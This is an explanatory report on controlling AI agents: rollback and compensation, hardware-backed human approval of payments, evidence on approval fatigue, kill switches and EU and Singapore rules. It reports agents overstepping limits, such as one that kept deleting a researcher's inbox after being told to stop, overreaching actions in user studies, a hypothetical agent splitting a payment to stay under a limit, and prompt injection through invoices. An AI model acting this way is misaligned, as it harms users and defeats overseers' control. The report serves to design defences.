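4. It adds a report of all this to the agent's context, so that the agent can tell the customer what happened instead of confirming the order.

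RAC needs actions paired with the ones that offset them, such as a charge with a refund. A developer can define these pairs in the agent's settings or in the tool's MCP description, for which Perera and colleagues propose a new annotation. If neither defines a pair, RAC uses a model to find the compensating action. The permission check should apply to the call to the alternative courier as it did to the original call, because the alternative might cost $60.

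### What the tests of RAC measured

Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery led by a language model, in both time and tokens. They ran the tests themselves, with three runs per problem. They had to repair the published SagaLLM code before they could use it for comparison, and its developers did not reply to their message, so the SagaLLM figures are for a modified version.

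In simulated customer service, success rates depend heavily on how success is defined, because an agent could succeed by handing the case to a person, as long as it left nothing half-done. On the telecom tasks, SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of runs but fully completed only 2%. Both rates were 99% for RAC, although it used about 176,000 tokens per task, compared with 100,000 for SagaLLM.

The more relevant tests introduced failures that the agent's instructions did not mention. In two tasks, a machine broke down, either temporarily or permanently. In the last task, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the more capable GPT-5.4.

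| Approach | Temporary breakdown | Permanent breakdown | Third booking fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0, then 0 | 0, then 3 | 0, then 0 |
| Agent with recovery instructions | 3, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 0, then 0 |
| SagaLLM, modified | 1, then 1 | 2, then 0 | 1, then 0 |
| RAC | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 | 2, then 0 |

Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the last column should worry a company that plans to replace its model. Only the flight task clearly requires undoing several completed steps, and with the more capable model no approach succeeded at it in any run. Perera and colleagues attribute the declines to hallucinations and say that firm conclusions need more results.

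This may be because RAC relied on the model to find the compensations in most of the tests. Pairs written by a developer stay the same when the model changes, so they should be safer. Perera and colleagues tested such pairs on some problems and had broadly similar success, but they report no result for the flight task.

RAC also recorded 15 compensations in the flight task, where cancelling the two bookings needs only two compensations. The agent apparently booked and cancelled repeatedly. In a simulation this only uses up tokens, but a real airline might charge a fee each time.

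Few other results are available for comparison. *Always-On Agents* counts 27 works with a rollback mechanism among 435 and states that none of the works reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it takes. That seems slightly too strong, since the survey itself cites Cordon, which has such figures at least for files. The count of 27 is an estimate. When a second person labelled a sample, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as having rollback. The survey recommends measuring how often recovery works, how much data it loses and how long it takes, as database operators already do.

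### When compensation isn't enough

Some effects can't be compensated for, and RAC handles these poorly. If it finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command, which has no opposite and shouldn't stop a recovery. But RAC would treat a tool that emails a customer's file to a stranger the same way, since that has no opposite either. Reversibility Classes more safely treats an unknown call as irreversible. A company that uses RAC should list the tools whose effects can't be undone and require approval before an agent calls them. Snapshot products such as Rubrik's have a similar limit outside a company's own systems, as Rubrik acknowledges.

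A compensation can also fail, for example because the payment provider is down or the deadline for a free cancellation has passed. In Perera and colleagues' published procedure, RAC stops at the first failed compensation and reports the error, so if the refund fails, the lamp stays reserved until someone deals with the report. Stopping is reasonable for the reason given above, but the shop needs someone to receive these reports and a list of the steps that still need attention.

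Permissions are a common cause of such failures. An agent with a narrow permission may be able to book couriers but not cancel the bookings. The shop can give the recovery software its own credential, valid only for bookings in the log of the failed run. This is safer than letting the agent cancel bookings, because the agent might cancel the wrong one during normal work.

Concurrent work causes errors that are harder to notice. Suppose the shop has ten lamps. One agent reserves a lamp, which leaves nine, and a second agent then sells two, which leaves seven. If the first order fails, its compensation should add one lamp, making eight. If it resets the recorded stock to ten instead, the shop could sell two lamps it doesn't have.

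Other tasks can also act on a reservation that is later cancelled, for instance by telling a customer that the last lamp is sold out. SagaLLM deliberately allows weaker separation between concurrent tasks, because strict separation would make them wait for each other. This is reasonable for a lamp, but the company may prefer to let the other tasks wait when the reservation is for a slot in an operating theatre schedule or the last of a credit limit.

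RAC is also limited here because it can only roll back the whole run. In the order for a lamp and a rug, it would cancel the rug too. Perera and colleagues argue that a partial recovery would seldom succeed after retries and alternatives have failed, but this argument is less convincing when the two deliveries are unrelated.

### Combining the two for one order

The shop can avoid some of these problems by holding the charge back. Many payment providers let a business reserve an amount on a card and collect it later.

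| Step | When it takes effect | What the shop does if a later step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the lamp | Immediately | Returns it to stock |
| Reserve $80 on the card | Immediately | Releases the reservation |
| Book the courier | Immediately | Cancels, for a $5 fee |
| Collect the $80 | After the courier confirms | Refunds it |
| Email the confirmation | After the payment succeeds | Sends a correction |

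If the courier booking fails now, the shop releases the amount held on the card and the reserved lamp. It has no payment to refund, and the customer hasn't received a false confirmation. The agent can write the email early, except for the tracking number, but the message stays in the outbox until the payment has gone through.

The harness has to enforce this sequence because an agent that chooses its own steps may send the email first. The mail tool should block the confirmation until the log contains a record of a successful payment for that order.

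## Human sign-off in the IBM, Auth0 and Yubico approval design

A harness can hold back a confirmation email until the log contains a payment, but it can't determine whether a supplier should receive half a million dollars. A company will therefore usually want a person to sign off on a payment that large. IT Brief's *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the three companies announced a joint design for obtaining this sign-off. IBM supplies the agents, Auth0 sells software that manages logins and permissions, and Yubico makes the YubiKey, a small device that its owner touches to confirm a login.

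### A $500,000 transfer, step by step

Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting, who co-wrote Yubico's announcement, gives the example of a request that reads "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X." Together with a technical guide, Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA*, the announcement implies this sequence:

1. An agent built on IBM's watsonx software proposes the transfer.
2. A "consent engine" compares the proposal with the company's policy. It lets routine actions through but holds this one, because the amount is above the company's limit.
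3. The agent's application sends Auth0 the approver's user ID and the details of the transfer. Auth0 returns an identifier for the request, and the run waits.
4. Auth0 notifies the approver, whose phone fetches the details and displays them.
5. The approver accepts and taps the YubiKey.
6. The application, which has been checking with Auth0 every few seconds, receives an access token that contains the approved details. The run resumes and the application submits the transfer.

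Kaul would also require a sign-off for payments to new counterparties, access to highly sensitive documents, code releases in critical systems, and security actions that could take a system offline.

The request and the reply follow Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard that Fernandez, Walter and colleagues define in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (2021). The person approves on a separate device that the agent doesn't control. This meets Crane's demand, made after the PocketOS deletion, for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. The standard's examples include a customer at a bank counter and a shopper at a payment terminal, where both screens can show the same short code so that the person can see they are approving the right transaction. When an agent works overnight, nobody is at its screen to compare codes, so the approver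 has to rely on the details in the request.

IBM calls the design "industry-first" and claims that it provides non-repudiation, meaning that approvers can't later deny their approval. Kaul claims that the tap proves the approver is physically present and that nobody can replay the approval or trigger it remotely. Neither announcement includes test results. The tap is good evidence only that someone had the right key in hand. Requiring the key stops an attacker who has only stolen a password, but the key has no screen, and a tap can't show that the person read the request.

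Non-repudiation also depends on what the key signs. If it signs only a login, the link between the approver and the $500,000 depends on Auth0's records. Kaul doesn't specify whether the key signs more than a login, and Auth0's guide covers approval by app and email but not by hardware key. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows* describes later firmware designed to sign each action separately, using an extension still in developer preview.

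### What makes a sign-off hold

The access token doesn't by itself limit the agent to the approved transfer. Auth0 checks only that the details are of a permitted type, such as "payment", and leaves the system that receives the token to check their content. The payment system therefore has to compare the amount and account in the token with those in the transfer. Otherwise the agent could get approval for one account and pay another. Albert Biketi, Yubico's product chief, made a similar point about a different partnership, calling hardware confirmation without runtime enforcement "a signature with no enforcement point."

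The comparison is of little use if the request leaves out something important. Here is the same transfer with some invented details:

| | What the approver's phone shows | What the transfer involves |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Vendor X | An account that replaced the supplier's old one yesterday |
| Amount | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Reason | September invoice | An invoice that a colleague paid this morning |

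Everything shown on the phone is true, but the payment is a duplicate and may go to a fraudster. According to Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization*, structured details are optional, so a company could easily build a request with this little detail. The harness should take the request's text from the tool call's arguments and add the facts that would change the approver's mind, such as a new account. If the model writes the summary instead, a hidden command in the invoice could influence what the approver reads.

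Coding agents have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains.

CIBA requires every request to expire, and its example allows 120 seconds. The application can request a longer period, which a treasurer in a meeting may need. The request's identifier stops working once the application has exchanged it for a token, but the token may remain valid afterwards. The payment system should therefore accept each approval for one transfer only, with an idempotency key to catch repeats. The application also shouldn't request a refresh token, because it could use one to obtain more access tokens without a new approval.

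The longer a request stays open, the more can change before the payment, so the harness should read the invoice and the supplier's record again just before it submits the transfer. If someone has paid the invoice or changed the account since the request, the harness should discard the approval and make a new request with the current facts.

In Auth0's flow, the application looks up the approver and supplies the user ID. The harness should take this ID from a fixed list of who may approve which payments, and exclude whoever entered the invoice. If the model chooses the approver, it could pick someone without the authority to approve half a million dollars. Infosecurity Magazine points out that the approver also needs a realistic chance to say no. An approver with fifty requests waiting and a supplier on the phone has little chance to do so.

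Auth0 returns an error if the approver declines or the request expires, and the company has to decide what happens next. A sensible default is to leave the invoice unpaid, log the refusal and pass the case to a named person. Without such a rule, the agent may look for another way to finish its task, such as splitting the payment into ten transfers of $50,000 that each fall below the limit. The limit should therefore apply to the total paid to each supplier over a period. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, similarly recommends that boundaries stay in place when an agent changes its plan.

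### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. These high rates are weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users did reject 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

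Planting an error is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output over one's own checking.

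The test has limits. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default on several plans. In auto mode, a second model checks actions in place of the user. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague request or an earlier approval as consent.

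People did much better in another experiment, though they still missed a lot. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. The prompts described each action in plain language and there were only 18, which may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's test. Some of the overreaching actions were also fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the participants who decided on every action allowed.

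People approve fewer actions one by one as they gain experience with an agent. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. By 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%, according to Blockchain News, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching for problems. Anthropic cautions that the product asks for approval by default, so some of the shift may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

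Turning off the requests can lead to damaged files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear (some reports fall into both groups). Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often automatic approval goes well.

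### Twice the output and less human review

Software teams provide the best record of what happens when AI produces more work than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A merged pull request is a proposed set of code changes that has been added to the main code.

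Among developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, a 2.09-fold increase. AI probably caused only part of this increase, since developers chose when to adopt the tools. A more cautious estimate by He et al. puts the tools' own effect at 1.46-fold.

Total volume grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. People did not keep up:

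| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the baselines for volume and review cover the same months, the number of changes no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share of pull requests approved without comment stayed at around half.

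The share of pull requests that developers merged hardly changed, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A lenient reviewer also keeps the merge rate high. The result is even less reassuring for a finance department, because a bad code change is usually easier to reverse than a bank transfer.

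The pattern elsewhere is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed code from 224 organizations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when it weighted the results by contributor. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, so their low rate partly predates their agents.

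### How much one reviewer can check

Suppose a company's agents propose 400 payments a day, of which 2%, or eight, are wrong. (In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, harmless runs triggered about 1.6 approval requests each, so 250 cases a day could be enough to produce 400 requests.) The following formulas give the results of a review policy:

*errors caught = N × e × r × c*

*review time = N × r × m*

Here *N* is the number of payments, *e* the error rate, *r* the share of payments that someone reviews, *c* the share of errors a reviewer catches, and *m* the minutes per review. A careful review takes three minutes and catches 60% of errors. The company has one reviewer, who has six hours a day for reviews. If she reviews all 400 payments, she has 54 seconds for each and catches 15% of errors. Both catch rates are assumptions loosely based on Yan's and Anthropic's results, and neither study tested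 payments.

Forty of the payments exceed $10,000 and average $50,000. The other 360 average $500. If errors are equally common in both groups, wrong payments total $43,600 a day on average.

| Policy | Reviews a day | Hours | Errors caught, of 8 | Value of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with enough staff | 400 | 20 | 4.8 | $26,160 |
| Everything, with one reviewer | 400 | 6 | 1.2 | $6,540 |
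| Only payments above $10,000 | 40 | 2 | 0.48 | $24,000 |
| Random sample of 10% | 40 | 2 | 0.48 | $2,616 |

The threshold prevents almost as much loss as full review with enough staff, in a tenth of the time. Having one person review everything prevents less loss than the threshold and takes three times as long. It catches more errors, but nearly all of them are small.

Checking a random sample prevents little loss directly, but it can show how often the agent is wrong. Over 20 working days, the reviewer would check 800 payments and find about ten errors. If a new model doubled the error rate, she would find about 19. If she used the threshold instead, she would learn nothing about payments below $10,000, which make up 90% of the total.

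The company could therefore review all 40 large payments before they go out and 40 of the small ones afterwards. This takes four hours and leaves the reviewer two hours for doubtful cases. About seven small errors would still get through each day, at a cost of roughly $3,600, so the company needs a way to correct them later.

An approval threshold based on transaction value works only where money is a good measure of harm. An email with a customer's file attached has no transaction value, and a fraudster who knows the limit can stay just below it. The company should also require approval for emails that disclose customer files and for payments of any amount to new payees.

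### Approving actions or supervising outcomes

Some people in the industry think approving individual actions is the wrong approach. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at the network equipment supplier Extreme Networks argues that people should instead evaluate outcomes, check that the agent stayed within its limits, and give feedback. People can start clicking approve without thinking, which makes it hard to determine who was responsible for a mistake. Reviewing every action also loses much of the benefit of using an agent.

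Anthropic's test gives this view its strongest support. The testers blocked only six dangerous commands that the automated check let through. Adding their review to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have caused a great many interruptions.

But supervising outcomes is too late for some actions, such as a $500,000 transfer to a fraudster. Most of the evidence on inattentive reviewers comes from people who saw many prompts in one sitting. A treasurer who receives two large requests a week may read them properly, though none of these studies tested that. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

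Supervision also depends on someone setting limits in advance, which people find hard. One group in Yan's experiment could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the agent then asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 133 of 199. Their overall rate of blocking such actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who decided on every action, though this comparison is less certain because Yan assigned some of the group later and not at random. All the groups reported feeling highly in control, so supervisors' confidence is not a reliable measure of a company's controls.

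The record also has to be complete. In the TechRadar article, an agent fixes a network fault overnight and a supervisor reviews the logs in the morning. The logs don't show that the agent made three other changes, broader than intended, because its limits didn't require it to flag them. The supervisor has approved a summary, as the treasurer did with "Vendor X".

Kaul doesn't want people to approve every action either, so the two sides disagree mainly about which actions need approval. It seems best for a person to approve each action that could cause a large loss before anyone would notice and reverse it. For the rest, enforced limits, complete logs and reviews of a random sample are probably safer than a stream of approval requests that nobody reads.

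### Stopping an agent

A supervisor who watches outcomes must be able to stop the agent, and telling it to stop isn't enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her command, like the code freeze at Replit, was only an instruction to the model.

A reliable stop works outside the model. In the payment example, it has several parts:

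- The harness refuses all further tool calls from the run and from any other agents it has started.
- The identity system revokes the agent's credentials. The payment system should also block the agent's account, because existing tokens may still work.
- The harness cancels waiting approval requests and discards approvals that it has not yet used. Otherwise a treasurer could tap her key ten minutes later and release a payment from a stopped run.
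- Someone checks whether any call that was in progress went through.

The company should save the run's state and list its open runs before anyone restarts the agent. A stop halfway through an order can leave a customer charged for a lamp they don't receive, so the person on duty also needs the compensation steps.

The agent's owner should be able to stop it without first convincing the team that depends on it. But a person is often too slow to stop an agent, as anyone would have been at PocketOS. Infosecurity Magazine suggests that unusual times, volumes or sequences of actions should trigger an investigation or automatic suspension. Claude Code's auto mode has a simple rule of this kind. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, it hands the decision back to the user, or ends the process if nobody is there to ask.

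A company should test these controls before relying on them, because vendors' documentation may not cover them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes 30 products in 45 fields each and found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Safety was one of the areas with the most gaps. A useful test is to stop the agent while one payment is in progress and another is waiting for approval, then check with the bank whether either payment went out.

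## What the EU AI Act and Singapore's agent framework ask for

Most companies can still choose whether to build controls such as audit records, sign-offs and a reliable way to stop an agent. In the European Union, the AI Act will make some of these controls compulsory for certain agents from December 2027. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is a general law on AI and covers agents only as one kind of AI system. Singapore's guidance is voluntary but written specifically for agents.

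### A hiring agent and an invoice agent

The AI Act's strictest duties for companies apply to high-risk systems. One group is systems used in the fields listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The other is AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

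A logistics company might run one agent that ranks job applicants and emails the rejections, and another that matches suppliers' invoices with orders and pays them. Under the EU AI Act, the hiring agent is high-risk because employment is a listed field. The invoice agent isn't, because paying invoices is not listed, even if the agent can send $500,000 to the wrong account. This fits the Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, since a company that pays the wrong supplier mostly harms itself. If the company also used the invoice agent to decide which individual customers should get credit, it would probably become high-risk.

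Some systems in the listed fields are exempt because they pose no significant risk. The provider must document its assessment that a system is exempt before the system goes into use, and authorities can request that documentation. An agent that only schedules interviews might be exempt, but one that ranks applicants almost certainly isn't.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Both dates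 still stood in early October 2026.

The Act requires much less for the invoice agent. Like every company that provides or uses AI, the agent's owner must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it. Before the Omnibus, the Act required companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

### How provider and deployer divide the duties

The Act distinguishes the provider of a system from its deployer. In the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The main duties for logs and oversight are as follows:

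| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Builds automatic logging (Article 12) and keeps the logs it controls (Article 19) | Keeps the logs it controls (Article 26) |
| Oversight | Builds controls into the system or specifies them for the deployer (Article 14) | Assigns suitable people to use them (Article 26) |
| Problems in use | Monitors the system after its release (Article 72) | Monitors it, reports risks and suspends use if necessary (Article 26) |

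If the logistics company buys its hiring agent from a software vendor, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. If the company builds the agent itself on a commercial language model, the company is probably both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The model's maker is then a supplier, and the Omnibus requires the provider and supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

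A deployer can also become a provider without intending to. *Article 43*, a summary by the compliance vendor Securiti, lists three ways: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a company's personnel department starts using a general office agent to rank applicants, the company probably takes on the provider's duties for that agent. The original vendor must then normally supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The company should therefore read the vendor's terms before using an agent for a new purpose.

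### Logs and how long to keep them

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after release and the deployer monitor it in use.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. It names no fields for a hiring agent's logs. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* also finds no specific guidance on which data to record. An entry with the model version, the tool call and its result would serve the article's purposes well, but this is an interpretation.

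*Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the same of the deployer. The vendor of the hiring agent may hold the model's inputs and outputs, while the company's personnel system records who received a rejection. Even if both keep their records for six months, there may be no way to match them. The contract should therefore require a shared run number and give the company access to the vendor's records.

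Six months may also be too short. If an applicant is rejected in January and complains in September, a company that keeps logs for only the minimum period will have deleted the relevant entries in July. Because the period has to suit the system's purpose, a regulator could reasonably expect the company to keep a hiring agent's logs for longer.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that a written retention policy is not enough evidence. It points out that companies often can't prove that their policy covers the AI system in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the system's logs.

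### Oversight without approval of every action

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
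- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action in advance. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, and even there it allows exceptions. So Article 14 would let the hiring agent reject applicants without a person's sign-off, as long as someone could monitor, overrule and stop it. However, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately restricts decisions that significantly affect people and involve no human judgment, so the company would probably still need a person involved in the decision.

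The Act doesn't explain what a safe state is for an agent. If a recruiter stops the hiring agent after it has emailed 40 of 80 rejections, the other 40 applicants are still waiting, and some of the first 40 may have been rejected wrongly. A sensible reading is that stopping the agent should also preserve the state of its unfinished runs, so that someone can finish or correct them.

The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organizational chart doesn't prove this, according to IAPP's article, which suggests looking for a named reviewer, their decision authority, the event that triggers an intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

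If the deployer has reason to believe that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The company therefore needs another way to process applications while the agent is off. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system. Before using a high-risk system on its own workforce, it must inform the affected employees and their representatives.

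Banks and other financial institutions meet the Act's monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. They keep the logs with the documentation that this law already requires.

### When a new model needs a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of a hiring agent does this without an outside body. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer will use the modified system.

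The definition in Article 3(23) applies to changes after the system has gone on the market or into service. It can be written as

*substantial modification = unplanned change ∧ (effect on compliance ∨ new purpose)*

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". "Unplanned" means that the provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment. An effect on compliance means that the change affects whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, which include logging and human oversight.

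Neither the definition nor Article 43 mentions replacing a model. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists a change of operating system or software architecture among the changes that may need a new assessment. A new language model is arguably a bigger change than a new operating system, since it determines how the agent ranks people. But the recital covers changes that may affect compliance, while the definition covers only changes that do. The definition should carry more weight, because a recital helps interpret a law but can't replace its rules.

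The table applies the definition to four invented cases. The answers are interpretations, and no authority has confirmed them.

| Change to the hiring agent | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The vendor switches to a new model as planned in the initial assessment, and the model passes the planned tests | No new assessment |
| The vendor makes an unplanned switch, and the new model ranks older applicants lower | New assessment, because the change affects compliance |
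| The vendor makes an unplanned switch, and thorough tests find no effect on any requirement | Probably no new assessment, though Recital 128 leaves some doubt |
| The model stays the same, but the employer starts using the agent to choose staff for promotion | New assessment if the initial one did not cover this purpose, and the employer may become the provider |

Article 43 also exempts predetermined changes in systems that continue to learn after release. Recital 128 describes such learning as a system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions. This exemption fits poorly when a vendor installs a new model, because the vendor decides to make that change. The definition's reference to planned changes is a better basis for exempting it.

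The Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A plan that lists the permitted range of models, the tests and the pass marks seems much easier to defend than a sentence reserving the right to change the model. A plan also helps because model providers decide when to retire their models. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice, so a vendor without a plan may have only that long to choose a replacement, test it and repeat the assessment.

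Controls outside the model should reduce this work. If the harness writes the log and enforces the stop, both stay in place when the model changes, and the provider mainly has to confirm that they still work. The provider must still retest the quality and fairness of the rankings. The recruiters also need to learn the new model's limits, since Article 14 requires that they be able to understand them.

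Replacing the model in an older system may bring that system under the high-risk duties. Article 111(2) gives a grace period to systems already on the market when those duties begin. As originally adopted, the article ended the grace period for any system whose design changed significantly. According to Cuatrecasas, the Omnibus clarified the scope of this grace period. A company that starts using a hiring agent in early 2027 and changes its model in 2028 should therefore check whether the change makes the agent subject to the high-risk duties.

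### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Singapore's framework applies to the invoice agent as well as the hiring agent, because it addresses any organization that deploys agents, whether it builds them or buys them. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, announced it on 22 January. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed the framework, which has four dimensions:

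1. **Limit the risks in advance.** The organization chooses suitable tasks and restricts the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.
2. **Make people accountable.** It defines checkpoints at which a person must approve.
3. **Use technical controls throughout the agent's life.** Examples are baseline tests and access only to approved services.
4. **Enable users to act responsibly.** It provides transparency and training.

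The fourth dimension distinguishes two groups of users. According to Conventus Law's summary, users such as customers and job applicants mainly need to know that an agent is being used, what its limits are, and whom they can contact. Employees who use agents in their work need training.

The checkpoints are more specific than anything in Article 14. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list four triggers from the framework in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. For the invoice agent, they could look like this:

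| Trigger for human approval | Invented example |
|---|---|
| High-stakes decision | A payment of $500,000 |
| Irreversible action | A transfer that the bank can't recall |
| Outlier behaviour | 90 payments in one night, when the agent normally makes ten |
| Boundary set by the user | Any payment to a new payee |

The third trigger is useful because it can catch a run of small payments that each stay below the limit. Read literally, the second trigger would also cover every harmless email, so companies should apply it only where the possible harm is large.

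The framework extends identity management to agents so that an organization can trace each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. It also calls for checks after deployment that the agent works as expected and has not been affected by model drift, a gradual change in performance. The same checks would be useful after a model is replaced, which is a more abrupt change.

IMDA published version 1.5 of the framework on 20 May 2026. It kept the four dimensions and expanded the guidance on technical controls, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) also mentions new material on third-party agents, multi-agent systems and automation bias. More than 60 companies gave feedback, and MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) names PwC,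 Tencent, Workday and Google among those in the framework's case studies.

The case studies show how companies have put the recommendations into practice. They are weaker evidence that the recommendations work, because the ministry had invited examples of responsible deployment, and companies whose agents had made costly mistakes had little reason to volunteer.

One of IMDA's case studies applies the framework to OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. The case study recommends running critical safeguards such as a kill switch on a separate control plane, for example in the infrastructure, where the agent can't tamper with them. For the invoice agent, the kill switch should work even if the agent can edit its own settings. Article 14 requires a way to stop a high-risk system but doesn't specify where it has to run.

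### Who builds the audit trail and who protects it

The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference Singapore organized in May 2026. It has no legal force, but its companion report on agents divides the work between developers and deployers in more detail than the AI Act does.

For auditability, the developer builds the logging. The log should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes, as well as the model's reasoning, such as plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced a decision. The developer also provides an interface where users can inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer adapts the logging to its own use, protects the logs against tampering, and sets up monitoring and alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them keeps their audit trails consistent.

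This division is sensible if the deployer controls the log storage. If the hiring agent runs entirely on the vendor's servers, the employer can't protect the logs itself. It can only require protection in the contract or regularly export a copy.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires only that logs be automatic and serve the purposes it lists. It doesn't mention protection against tampering, so a company that wants evidence it can defend in a dispute has to do more than the article requires. Bengio and colleagues cite Article 12 as the most explicit example of a logging rule, but it only partly supports their claim that regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions.

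The Consensus also assigns responsibility for reversing an agent's effects, when necessary, to whoever controls the environment in which it runs. That may be the deployer, the platform or both. This fits the PocketOS case, where only Railway's engineers could restore the recent data. But neither a company nor its software vendor can take an invoice payment back from another firm's bank account.

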